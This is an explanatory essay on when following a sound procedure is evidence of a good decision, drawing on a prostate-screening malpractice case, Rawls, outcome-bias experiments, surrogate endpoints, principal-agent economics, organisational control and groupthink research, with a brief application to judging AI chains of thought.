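# When does a sound procedure guarantee a sound decision? Evidence from government, medicine, software proof and AI oversight

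## What does it mean to judge a decision by its procedure?

Judging a decision by its procedure means asking how someone reached it and setting aside, at least at first, whether it was right. Courts, hospitals, government departments and engineering firms work this way because they often cannot check the decision itself. An appeal judge did not see the crime, and a hospital director cannot re-examine every patient. They check instead that the decision-maker took the required steps, and they treat a correct procedure as a sign of a good decision. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now make the same inference when they inspect a system's written reasoning or a company's safety procedures, because AI systems produce more than anyone can judge directly.

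A malpractice case from Virginia shows how hard it can be to infer that a decision was sound from the procedure behind it. On 19 July 1999 Daniel Merenstein, then a third-year resident in family medicine, examined a 53-year-old man. By his account in *Winners and Losers* (Merenstein, 2004), he explained the risks and benefits of screening for prostate cancer, rather than simply ordering the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), and noted the conversation in the chart. The man's next doctor ordered the test without such a conversation. The PSA level was very high, and the cancer was advanced and incurable. The man sued, and in June 2003 a jury cleared Merenstein but found his residency programme liable for $1 million.

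Nearly all the national guidelines recommended what Merenstein says he did. Woolf and Krist (2005) recount in *The Liability of Giving Patients a Choice* that in the early 1990s the American Cancer Society and the American Urological Association advocated screening, while the US Preventive Services Task Force held that the evidence was insufficient for any recommendation. Over the following decade, although the evidence on the test remained uncertain, these bodies came to agree on a procedure called "shared decision making", in which doctor and patient weigh the test together.

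The trial involved four things that are easy to confuse. *Conformity* is whether the decision-maker followed the specified steps. The patient said that the conversation never took place, but Merenstein had his chart note as evidence that it did. The *soundness* of a procedure is how reliably it yields good decisions when people follow it. The plaintiff's lawyer argued that even a well-conducted conversation was the wrong procedure, and four physicians testified that they just run the test on men over 50. *Decision quality* is how good the choice was given the information and aims at the time, which for this patient meant weighing false alarms and needless treatment against a chance of catching a cancer early. The *outcome* is what happened afterwards, including the effects of luck. It was terrible, but Merenstein maintains that the medical literature did not support the idea that earlier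 detection would have changed it.

Anyone who infers a good decision from a correct procedure therefore assumes both that the decision-maker followed the steps and that the steps are reliable. Either assumption can be false while the other is true, as when a doctor skips a sound protocol or follows a bad one exactly. The plaintiff's lawyer in Virginia attacked both assumptions. The split verdict is consistent with Merenstein's reading that the jury trusted the doctor more than the procedure his programme taught him, but a verdict is weak evidence of what jurors were thinking.

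The first link is weaker than it looks, because institutions seldom watch the steps happen and rely on records instead. *Can shared decision-making reduce medical malpractice litigation?* reviews a simulation in which Barry and colleagues, after the trial, presented versions of the case to six focus groups of mock jurors. Three groups heard a version in which the physician's notes did not mention any discussion of PSA screening, and 83% of their members concluded that the physician had fallen short of the standard of care. "Not documented, not done," one of them remarked. But physicians can have a conversation without recording it, and a note does not prove that the conversation went well. Conformity also depends on whose procedure is used as the standard. Merenstein thought it likely that more than half of physicians ordered the test without discussion, so a physician who discussed it first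 could follow the guidelines and still depart from common practice.

Evidence on the second link can arrive decades after a decision. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos, Månsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that after a median of 23 years, PSA screening had prevented one death from prostate cancer for every 456 men invited, compared with one for every 628 at 16 years. This strengthens the case for testing, but it does not make a reasonable choice in 1999 a bad one, because nobody had those figures then and the trial measured the effect of inviting men to be screened, not the effect of discussing the test with them.

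### Where procedure is a proxy and where it is the standard

How much a procedure can establish about a decision depends on the kind of case. In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) distinguished three kinds by whether a standard for the right result exists apart from the procedure and whether some procedure is sure to reach that result.

In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for a fair outcome and a procedure guaranteed to meet it. Suppose several people want to divide a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. If one person cuts the cake and takes the last piece, that person will cut equally, because any larger piece would go to someone else. Rawls notes that this guarantee assumes the cutter can divide the cake evenly and wants as much of it as possible. He thought perfect procedural justice was rare, if not impossible, in matters of much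 practical interest.

Rawls uses the criminal trial as an example of imperfect procedural justice. The standard is clear enough: the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no set of legal rules always produces that result. A court can follow every rule of evidence and still convict an innocent man, even if nobody is at fault. Rawls attributes such a miscarriage to "a fortuitous combination of circumstances".

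Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for judging the outcome. Suppose people freely make a series of bets with zero expected gain, and nobody cheats. Whatever distribution of money results is fair because it came from those bets. Rawls adds that people must actually carry out the procedure. Otherwise, almost any distribution of money would count as fair, since such bets could have produced it.

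Procedure is a proxy only in the cake case and the trial, where people measure it in place of a result that someone could in principle judge separately. In the fair gamble, there is no separate standard for judging the result, so people can only check whether anyone broke the rules. People make a mistake when they treat a trial like a gamble and argue that a verdict must be correct because the hearing was fair.

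People can disagree about which kind a case belongs to. Rawls wanted to treat the distribution of income and wealth in a just society as a matter of pure procedure, meaning that if the institutions are right, we should accept whatever distribution results. A utilitarian judges every distribution by how much satisfaction it produces overall. That is an independent standard, so the utilitarian regards the same institutions as imperfect instruments. Medical treatment, program code and factual answers are easier to classify. A patient's health, or a program's behaviour when it runs, does not depend on whether anyone followed the rules for producing it.

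Even where a standard for the right decision exists, it may be impossible to meet in practice. *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), by the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon, draws a distinction that helps with such cases. Behaviour is substantively rational when it is appropriate to given goals within given conditions and constraints, and procedurally rational when it results from "appropriate deliberation". Finding the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional requirements at known prices is a problem of substantive rationality. A routine calculation gives the answer, and how anyone arrived at it makes no difference. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest route through many cities could in principle find it by checking every route, but the number of routes grows so fast that for large problems no computer could finish. It is therefore reasonable to ask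 only for an efficient method of finding good routes.

Simon thought most real problems were like this. Chess books teach procedures, such as how to spot the important features of a position, and expert players rarely examine as many as 100 branches of play before moving. They stop when they find a move that is good enough. Even the programs that now beat every human player search only part of the game. So it can be reasonable to judge people by their procedure, because often nobody, including the judge, can compute the best decision.

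A careful procedure isn't necessarily a sound one. Simon cites experiments in which people are rewarded for predicting the next symbol in a random sequence made up of 70% one symbol and 30% another. They would be right 70% of the time if they always guessed the more common symbol, but almost nobody does this. People think harder than that rule requires, looking for a pattern, and end up guessing each symbol about as often as it occurs. This makes them right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

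### Why outcomes mislead as well

The alternative is to judge a decision by its outcome, but this has its own problem. The classic evidence comes from *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, in which the psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people rate a decision lower after a bad result even when they know everything the decision-maker knew, and so can learn nothing more about the decision from the result.

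In the first of Baron and Hershey's five experiments, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate, and the man lived in one version and died in another. Across seven such pairs, the students rated the decision 0.70 points higher after a success. Seven of the eight students who were asked whether outcomes ought to count said no, but the ratings of those seven were still higher after successes. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, though all four had also given higher ratings after successes.

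A sample of 20 is small, and each student saw both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read one version only. They had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The gap was wider:

| Who decided to operate | Baron and Hershey: patient lived / died | Aiyer and colleagues: patient lived / died |
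|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.85 / −0.05 | 1.81 / 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.00 / 0.75 | 1.76 / 0.90 |

The replication also complicates the original story, because the great majority of participants saw nothing wrong with counting the outcome. Only 44 thought it should not count, and they showed the bias too (1.71 against 0.96). Neither study included a version with no outcome, so it is unclear from them whether success inflates the ratings or failure depresses them.

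Baron and Hershey's later experiments showed that some simple explanations could not fully account for the bias. In the third, a fair roulette wheel settled monetary gambles, so people could not suspect that the decision-maker knew more than the story told. Winning still raised the rating by about 10 points on a scale from −30 to 30. In the fourth, the physician who decided never performed the operation, so a death could not reflect on that physician's surgical skill, and the bias shrank to about 3 points.

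In the fifth experiment, 111 students said whether they would let a fellow student choose between two decks of cards on their behalf, when a red card paid each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the proportion of red cards in the other was unknown. In two of the four conditions, the fellow student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards, and makes less sense after a red one. Yet the subjects preferred a fellow student who had been lucky to one who had chosen better. When the fellow student had won both draws, 13 subjects became more willing to hand over the choice and 1 became less willing. When the fellow student had lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

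Outcomes can still be evidence about a decision, and Baron and Hershey name two situations in which it is right to use them. First, someone judging a decision without knowing what the decision-maker knew can reasonably suspect that a disaster had visible warning signs. Second, the results of many similar decisions show the true odds. One death after a bypass is almost no evidence about the decision to operate, because about one sound decision in twelve ends that way. But if 160 of 1,000 patients die where the surgeons expected 80, something is wrong with the estimate, the selection of patients or the surgery.

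Luck can make a bad decision look good or a good one look bad. In *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026), the statisticians Mark Otto and MinJae Lee call a bad decision with a good result "dumb luck" and consider it the dangerous combination because it teaches people to repeat the mistake. In their example, from duck hunting regulation, the official model unexpectedly prescribed a generous season in a dry year with few ducks. The technical team went along with it to keep everyone committed to the system, but the regulators then declined to use the full season. Otto and Lee leave open whether the team had decided well or the regulators' restraint had rescued it.

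*Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a National Academies guide for executives of US state transport departments, ranks process above outcome. Consultants wrote it, and the National Academies state that its conclusions are not necessarily their own. Its main illustration is poker, where the right play is the one most likely to win, even at 51%, and players criticize judging a hand by who won it as "resulting". The analogy supports procedure less than it seems to. Poker players know that their method is sound because they can calculate the odds and because it makes money over thousands of hands. A director who must choose how to rebuild one collapsed bridge can't confirm the method in either way.

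The guide lists four marks of a good decision. Factual competence means that the decision fits the facts and the decision-maker's picture of the world is accurate. Value competence means that the decision fits the values of the person or organisation. Practicality covers timing and whether politicians, staff and the public will accept the decision. Adaptivity means that the decision-maker can change course as facts, values or circumstances change. Only the last is mainly about procedure. An executive can consult every required source and still lack factual competence because their picture of the world is false. The guide also recommends good process because it will stand up to later scrutiny by legislators and the press. That is a reason to want a defensible decision, but only indirectly a reason to expect a good one. Its companion volume, the National Academies' *Creating a Guide to Advance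 the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), sets out nine steps from clarifying the decision to implementing it. It also states that no single sequence of steps assures good decisions in all circumstances, and includes the heading "Don't Use Protocol as a Crutch".

### The same distinctions in AI

A *language model* is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to continue a text, and then train further to answer questions and carry out instructions. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before the answer, which researchers call the *chain of thought*. An *agent* is a language model that can act, for example by searching the web, running programs or editing files, and that uses the result of each action to choose the next. In *training by reward*, or reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts and adjust its internal parameters so that high-scoring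 behaviour becomes more frequent. They can score the final result, the steps, or both. A model's *output* is the answer or program it produces, and the *outcome* is what happens once somebody relies on it. A chain of thought, like Merenstein's chart note, records a procedure. Before relying on it, a reader has to ask whether the model really reached its answer that way, and then whether that method is a good one.

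## When does evidence about procedure tell us anything about the decision?

A correct procedure is evidence of a good decision only if it is more common among good decisions than among bad ones. Bayes' rule, a theorem in probability, shows how much knowing that the procedure was correct should change the estimated probability that the decision was good.

Suppose a grants agency makes 1,000 funding decisions a year, and 700 of them are good given what the officials knew at the time. An auditor who cannot judge the decisions themselves checks whether each file shows that the official took the required steps. Officials took them in 90% of the good decisions and 50% of the bad ones. The auditor therefore finds 780 conforming files, 630 from good decisions and 150 from bad ones. Before opening a file, the auditor should be 70% confident that the decision was good. Finding that the file conforms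 should raise this to 81% (630 out of 780).

The calculation is easier to reuse in terms of odds:

P(good | conforms) / P(bad | conforms) = [P(good) / P(bad)] × [P(conforms | good) / P(conforms | bad)]

The last term is the *likelihood ratio*, here 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Multiplying the starting odds of 7 to 3 by 1.8 gives 4.2 to 1, which is 81% again. If the ratio is 1, conformity is no evidence, however strict the procedure and however careful the auditor. The ratio can fall below 1, for instance if officials who know their case is weak take more care over the paperwork than their colleagues.

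In this agency, a missed step is stronger evidence than a complete file. Of the 220 files that fail the check, 70 come from good decisions, so a failed check should lower the auditor's confidence that a decision was good from 70% to 32%. That confidence also depends on how many of the agency's decisions are good overall. If only 30% were good, a file that passed the check would leave the auditor 44% confident.

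A bad decision can conform to procedure because the procedure is weak or because the file records steps that nobody took, and the likelihood ratio does not distinguish between these causes. A high ratio also does not show that the procedure causes good decisions. Able officials may both choose well and keep good files, in which case making everyone else follow the steps would improve the files without changing the decisions.

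Suppose the agency does this, and bad decisions now conform 85% of the time. The auditor finds 885 conforming files, of which 630 still contain good decisions, so a conforming file justifies only 71% confidence that its decision was good. The compliance rate has risen from 78% to 88.5% with no increase in good decisions, and the check is now almost useless as evidence of a good decision.

The agency could instead ask experts to review the decisions themselves. If the experts approve 90% of the good decisions and 20% of the bad ones, their approval is much stronger evidence of a good decision than a conforming file. But if the merits of a grant are so hard to judge that the experts also approve 80% of the bad decisions, the original procedural check is better evidence.

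| What the agency checks | Good decisions that pass | Bad decisions that pass | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 90% | 50% | 1.80 | 81% |
| Procedure, once bad decision-makers learn to conform | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 71% |
| Output, when experts can judge it well | 90% | 20% | 4.50 | 91% |
| Output, when experts can barely judge it | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 72% |
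| Procedure (original) and output (judged well) | 81% | 10% | 8.10 | 95% |

The 95% in the last row comes from multiplying the two ratios, which is correct only if the errors of the two checks are independent given the quality of the decision. This means that a bad decision the experts approve is no more likely than any other bad decision to have a conforming file. A false figure in an application could break this assumption by misleading both the official who followed every step and the expert who reviewed the award. If all 60 bad decisions that the experts approve also had conforming files, while the errors on good decisions stayed independent, 567 good decisions and 60 bad ones would pass both checks. About 90% of the decisions that passed would then be good, slightly worse than with the experts alone, because the procedural check would reject some good decisions and catch no further bad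 ones.

### When a proxy can stand in for the real thing

Medical statisticians have worked out in detail when a proxy can replace the outcome that matters. A clinical trial that counts deaths may need thousands of patients and many years, so researchers often measure a quicker *surrogate endpoint*, such as tumour size or blood pressure. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate as one for which a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true endpoint. This is a stricter standard than good correlation with the true endpoint, which some researchers accepted as sufficient.

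He turned the definition into a condition that researchers can check against data:

λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t))

Here λ is the rate at which patients reach the true endpoint, such as death, at time t. S(t) is the history of the surrogate up to time t, and x is the treatment. The condition requires that once a doctor knows the history of a patient's surrogate, knowing the treatment doesn't improve the forecast of the true endpoint. The surrogate must also predict the true endpoint to some degree, and Prentice has to exclude cases in which a treatment changes the surrogate in ways whose effects on average risk exactly cancel out.

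A surrogate that correlates with survival can still mislead, because a treatment may also affect survival in ways the surrogate doesn't capture. A cancer drug might shrink tumours but kill patients through its toxicity. A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular treatments. Prentice thought that blood pressure readings might serve for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol, even though both kinds of drug aim to prevent heart disease.

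One of his examples shows how demanding the condition is. His colleagues in Seattle were studying whether a diagnosis of "advanced" breast cancer could replace death from breast cancer in trials of mammography. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women outside it ran almost no risk of dying from the disease, and strict enough that women inside it faced the same risk whether or not they had been screened. Widening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder.

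Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that qualify. He pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the intervention and control groups came to differ substantially in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected difference in deaths from coronary heart disease. Molenberghs et al. (2002) note that his condition is not straightforward to verify and matches his definition exactly only when the endpoints are binary.

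The same reasoning applies to process measures, such as the share of sepsis patients who receive every step of a treatment protocol. In the grants agency, conformity is the surrogate, decision quality is the true endpoint, and the drive to make officials follow the steps is the treatment. Prentice's condition requires a file's conformity to be equally good evidence of a good decision with and without the drive. The condition fails here because, with the drive, the share of good decisions falls from 81% to 71% among conforming files and rises from 32% to 61% among non-conforming files. An evaluator who looked only at compliance would wrongly conclude that the drive had improved decisions.

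### When it pays to watch how someone works

Economists reached a more encouraging conclusion by asking when an employer should use information about conduct. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considered a *principal*, such as an owner, who hires an *agent* but cannot see how hard the agent works. The outcome depends on the agent's effort and on luck. If pay depends only on the outcome, the agent has a reason to work but also bears the risk of bad luck, and people who dislike risk want to be paid for bearing it.

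Holmstrom asked when both sides could gain by basing pay on some further signal as well, such as a supervisor's observations. His answer, now known as the informativeness principle, is that they can gain if and only if the signal carries information about the agent's action that the result does not already carry. Let x be the result, y the signal and a the action. The signal is worthless exactly when the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors:

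f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

When the action a appears only in the factor that leaves out the signal y, anyone who knows the result x learns nothing more about the action from the signal. Statisticians then call x a *sufficient statistic* for a. In every other case the signal has some value, however noisy, and Holmstrom concluded that both parties could benefit from "even the most casual supervision".

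His example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. The part that fails may be one the repairman maintains or one he cannot control. If the owner can find out which part failed, a better contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when the failure was outside his control. The same principle would apply to a chart note, or to a score for each step of a language model's reasoning, if it provided information about the work that the result did not.

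Holmstrom considered arrangements in which an owner saves money by investigating the agent's conduct only after a sufficiently bad result, or at random, and found that the information still has value. Malpractice courts resemble the first arrangement, because patients who are well don't sue.

*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes how researchers have used the principle to test whether chief executives' pay is efficient, by looking for informative signals that their contracts leave out. But the principle holds under conditions that real institutions may not meet. Holmstrom's result assumes that the signal costs nothing to obtain and use, and it does not show how much the signal is worth. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring an agent who is indifferent to risk, because such an agent can bear the consequences of the result.

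The auditor of the grants agency wants to find out which decisions are good, whereas the owner in Holmstrom's model can already predict how hard a rational agent will work under a given contract, and uses the signal to give the agent a reason to work harder. A procedural check can therefore be worth having for its effect on conduct, even if it is poor at sorting good decisions from bad ones.

### Why rewarding the measurable backfires

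The agent in that model supplies only one thing, effort, but most jobs have several parts, some much easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that the best contract for such jobs may leave out even a perfectly accurate measure.

They took up a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to drill the basic skills in the test. In the model, a teacher divides effort between tested and untested skills, and the school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate α for each unit of measured performance. The best rate is

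α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the school of a little more effort on tested and untested skills. The C terms describe how the burden of effort on the teacher changes, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of untested teaching that a teacher drops for each extra unit of tested teaching. The numerator is therefore the gain from more tested teaching minus the loss from the untested teaching it displaces. Suppose a teacher drops half an hour of untested teaching for each extra hour of tested teaching, and untested teaching is worth twice as much per hour. The gain and loss then cancel, so the best bonus is zero. The denominator reduces any bonus further when test scores are noisy (σ²) and the teacher dislikes risk (r).

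Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a more extreme version for a building contractor. A homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is courteous and attentive to detail, and the job is worthless without some courtesy and attention to detail. Any reward for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all their effort into punctuality, so the best contract pays a fixed sum. This result depends on the assumptions that the contractor finds effort on either task equally burdensome and would willingly do some work without a bonus.

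The model offers an explanation of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. Suppose the grants agency starts paying a bonus for complete files. Officials spend more time on paperwork and less on weighing applications, and the share of good decisions falls from 70% to 65%. If 90% of the good decisions and 85% of the bad ones now conform, compliance rises from 78% to 88%, but a conforming file justifies only 66% confidence that the decision was good. This can happen without anyone falsifying anything, but some people do cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave pupils answers to the statewide tests to improve her performance rating.

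An employer can remedy this by weakening the reward, or by dividing the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and someone else does the rest for a steady wage. It can also restrict what people do instead of rewarding them for doing it well. In the model, a firm should be strictest about employees' private business in working hours when their work is hard to measure, because it cannot use pay to hold their attention. This is a reason to impose some bureaucratic rules, but not to treat obedience to them as a sign of good work.

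### Organisations that cannot see their results

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, argued that whether an organisation can control its staff by watching conduct or has to measure results depends on whether managers can measure the output and how well they understand the process that produces it.

| | Managers fully understand the process | Managers do not fully understand the process |
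|---|---|---|
| They can measure output well | Check conduct or output (Apollo moon programme) | Check output (women's fashion boutique) |
| They cannot measure output well | Check conduct (tin can plant) | Neither works; rely on selection and shared values (research laboratory) |

In a tin can plant, a manager who sees every machine and worker following the correct steps knows that the cans are good without looking at them. Cans are easy to inspect, but the same reasoning applies to outputs that are hard to measure. If following the steps guarantees a good can, a bad can never comes from a conforming process, so the likelihood ratio is infinite. The owner of a boutique, by contrast, cannot write down what makes a buyer successful, but can see which dresses end up at a discount. The Apollo programme could have monitored the steps or judged the results. Hundreds of ground controllers monitored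 every step because even one failure was unacceptable.

In a research laboratory, nobody can specify the steps that lead to a discovery, and the discovery's value may take fifty years to become clear. Ouchi argued that such organisations choose people carefully, after long professional training, and keep them committed through rituals such as seminars and journal articles. He called this "clan" control. It works only if people largely want the same thing, because nobody is measuring whether they are achieving it.

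Checking conduct also takes a lot of labor. Ouchi studied the parts division of a large company where 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. Storing and dispatching the items took about 1,400 people, of whom about 150 were managers. The buyers could compare competing bids, so they didn't need to know whether a supplier's methods were efficient. The warehouse foremen had to watch people work because they had no such prices to compare.

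The political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) proposed a similar scheme for government, sorting agencies by whether managers can observe their staff's work and whether they can observe its results. Managers can observe both in *production* agencies, only the results in *craft* agencies, only the work in *procedural* agencies, and neither in *coping* agencies. Procedural agencies have the most reason to manage by rules.

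Police departments also have trouble measuring results. *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* (Wilson, 1993) argues that no real measure of a city police force's overall success exists, because so much besides policing affects crime. Proposed substitutes "almost always turn out to be process measures", such as response times and arrest rates, which may have no relation to public order. Wilson proposed measuring results on a small scale instead. A department could pick one troubled neighbourhood, pay a resident to count drug dealers and sleeping vagrants at set times, and survey residents by telephone before and after the police try something.

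In *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, Resh and Cho (2019) measured how visible results are across the US federal government. They coded more than 20,000 objectives from agencies' reports for 2000 to 2012 by whether success depended directly on the agency's work or on outside factors. They were studying leadership, and found that politicization lowered performance in production and craft agencies, as Wilson had predicted. This suggests that the visibility of results matters for how an agency should be run, but it does not show whether agencies with hidden results rely more on procedure.

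Ouchi's plant manager and Wilson's police chief both look at conduct. The manager does so knowing that the right steps produce good cans, while the chief measures arrests because they are easy to count. To learn how often bad decisions follow the procedure, someone has to identify some bad decisions, which is hardest in the organisations that rely most on procedural checks.

An organisation can thoroughly judge a sample of decisions to estimate roughly what share of bad ones have conforming files. If the grants agency paid a panel to re-examine 100 decisions, the panel would find about 30 bad ones, perhaps 15 of them with conforming files. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be between about 32% and 68%. Even if the agency knew all the other figures exactly, a conforming file could justify between 76% and 87% confidence that the decision was good. The agency would also have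 to repeat the review periodically, since officials may learn to make their files conform.

### If the decision is known to be good

Suppose the panel is infallible and has found that a particular grant was a good decision. The auditor then sees from the file that the official followed every step. This cannot raise the auditor's confidence that the decision was good, which is already 100%. Does following the procedure still make the decision itself better?

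Philosophers call a close relative of this question the *swamping problem*. The simplest form of reliabilism defines knowledge as true belief that comes from a reliable process, meaning one that usually produces true beliefs. Most people think knowledge is worth more than a belief that merely happens to be true. Linda Zagzebski objected that reliability cannot explain this difference in value. An espresso that tastes good is no better for having come from a reliable machine, and a true belief is likewise no better for having come from a reliable source. Meylan (2007) notes in *The Value Problem of Knowledge* that Richard Swinburne had already raised the objection in 1999.

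The swamping problem gets its name from the idea that the value of good coffee swamps the value of the reliability of the machine that made it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, reliabilists seem to go wrong by placing the whole value of a process in its tendency to produce the desired effect. Once the effect is there, that tendency adds nothing. Kvanvig (2010), in *The Swamping Problem Redux*, traces the problem to the fact that values do not always add up, so a true belief with a good justification need not be worth more than the true belief alone.

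Many virtue epistemologists reply that a true belief can have value as an achievement. On their view, a person who reaches the truth through ability deserves credit that a lucky guesser does not, much as people admire a skilful shot more than a fluke that hits the same target. Other philosophers accept that knowledge has no special value over true belief and look for that value in something else, such as understanding. A third, partly psychological reply is that reliable processes are valuable as a type because they usually lead to truth, and people come to value them for their own sake, even when they already have the truth.

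The reply that matters most for institutions came from Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson: a good cup from a reliable machine makes the next cup more likely to be good, because the same machine will probably make it. Suppose the panel knows that two officials in the grants agency have each made one good decision, the first by following the steps and the second by skipping them. If each works the same way next time, and the auditor knows nothing else about them, the original figures give the first official an 81% chance of making a good decision and the second a 32% chance.

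Kvanvig objects that this extra value depends on regularities that happen to hold in the future, not on the nature of knowledge itself. If someone throws the reliable machine away after one cup, the extra value is lost. This is a serious problem for an account of why knowledge is always worth more than true belief, but less serious for the agency, which only needs to expect the official to work in much the same way next year.

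## Do better decision procedures lead to better results?

The grants agency is hypothetical. Researchers have looked for a link between procedure and results most directly by studying American presidents' decisions during international crises. These crises leave detailed accounts of how advisers deliberated, and experts can rate the consequences.

### Presidents in crises

This research grew out of the psychologist Irving Janis's theory of *groupthink*, in which members of a close-knit group care more about agreeing than about appraising their options realistically. As Esser (1998) recounts in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Janis developed the theory from four American policy disasters, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and contrasted them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He could not also use those cases to test the theory, because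 he had picked them knowing how they turned out.

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, scored a wider set of 19 crises between 1947 and 1973 for seven symptoms of defective decision-making that Janis and Leon Mann had listed ten years earlier. The symptoms are considering too few alternatives, considering too few objectives, failing to re-examine the preferred option, failing to re-examine rejected options, searching poorly for information, reading that information selectively, and making no contingency plans. Outside experts rated how each crisis affected vital US interests and the level of international conflict. Crises with many symptoms tended to end worse for the United States and were more likely to increase conflict.

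Nineteen cases are too few to show how strong such a link is. If the sample correlation were 0.6, for example, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.83.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, challenged the study on its best-documented case, the missile crisis of 1962. In light of new evidence, the sources Herek and colleagues had used appeared incomplete, and Welch questioned both their conclusions and their criteria for a good procedure. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Rescoring one of the 19 cases would probably not weaken a strong correlation much. But if the sources for the best-documented crisis were incomplete, those for the other 18 are unlikely to be better.

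A single score for the missile crisis would also be hard to interpret. Esser describes an argument by Clark McCauley that Kennedy's advisers made two decisions. They quickly agreed that a tough military response was necessary, which McCauley classed as groupthink, then carefully considered what form it should take and chose a naval blockade. The peaceful ending came after both decisions, so it is evidence for careful deliberation only if the second decision was responsible for it. Luck may also have contributed. A United States Institute of Peace report treats the crisis as an example of "the haphazard returns of crisis management".

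Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied a new sample of 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. They coded each decision-making process from case studies, and 21 foreign policy experts rated each decision's effects on national interests and international conflict. They analyzed the data with regression, which estimates how closely each factor is related to the outcome when the others are held constant. Situational factors, such as stress and lack of time, mattered very little for the outcomes or for how well the group processed information. Group structure and the quality of information processing were both significantly related to the outcomes.

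This is encouraging for anyone trying to improve procedures, because governments can choose how their advisers work even when they can't control how much time a crisis allows. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) examined what had caused the errors in processing information in the original 19 crises. It identified five conditions, including the lack of any tradition of impartial leadership or of methodical procedures. Schafer and Crichlow later extended their analysis to 39 cases across nine administrations in *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, and again concluded that the process significantly affects the outcome.

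### Other explanations for the link

People who code a decision procedure from histories of a crisis usually know how the crisis ended. Since people rate the same decision lower after a bad result, coders may also find more defects in the deliberations that led to it. The histories themselves could have the same slant, because historians search harder for mistakes after a disaster than after a success. Keeping coders unaware of what the researchers expect does not help much, because they still know how events such as the Vietnam War turned out. *Tell It Like It Is* (Kelman, Sanders and colleagues, 2014) reports that Philip Tetlock and colleagues took this precaution in 1992, when they reanalysed Janis's cases and found that good advisory processes went with good outcomes.

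At worst, this makes the theory circular. An article in The Psychologist criticizes the "essentially tautological view" that groupthink is whatever group processes come before a poor outcome. Asking separate experts to rate the outcomes, as both crisis studies did, reduces this risk. Random disagreement among those experts is a smaller problem, because it would normally weaken a correlation rather than create one.

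Careful deliberation could also be linked to good outcomes because governments deliberate more carefully in easy crises. Suppose they do so in 80 of 100 easy crises but only 30 of 100 hard ones. Suppose also that 80% of easy crises and 30% of hard ones end well, regardless of how governments deliberate. Of the 110 crises with careful deliberation, 73 end well, or 66%. Of the 90 without it, 37 do, or 41%. Careful deliberation appears to raise the success rate by 25 percentage points, even though it has no effect in this example.

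Schafer and Crichlow's finding about stress and time pressure is only a partial answer, because a crisis can be hard in other ways, such as when the opponent is strong. Keller, Yang and James (2022), in *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises*, controlled for the balance of power and the setting of the conflict. They coded every US case in an existing database of international crises rather than choosing cases by hand. Leaders' traits, the structure of their advisory groups and the political context still helped explain the severity of the violence the United States used. However, the amount of force a president uses is itself largely a decision, and using more force isn't always a worse decision.

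A government that deliberates well may settle a dispute before anyone calls it a crisis, so these studies could miss some of the best results of good procedure even if they covered every crisis. As in the grants agency, able people may also account for both the good procedure and the good results.

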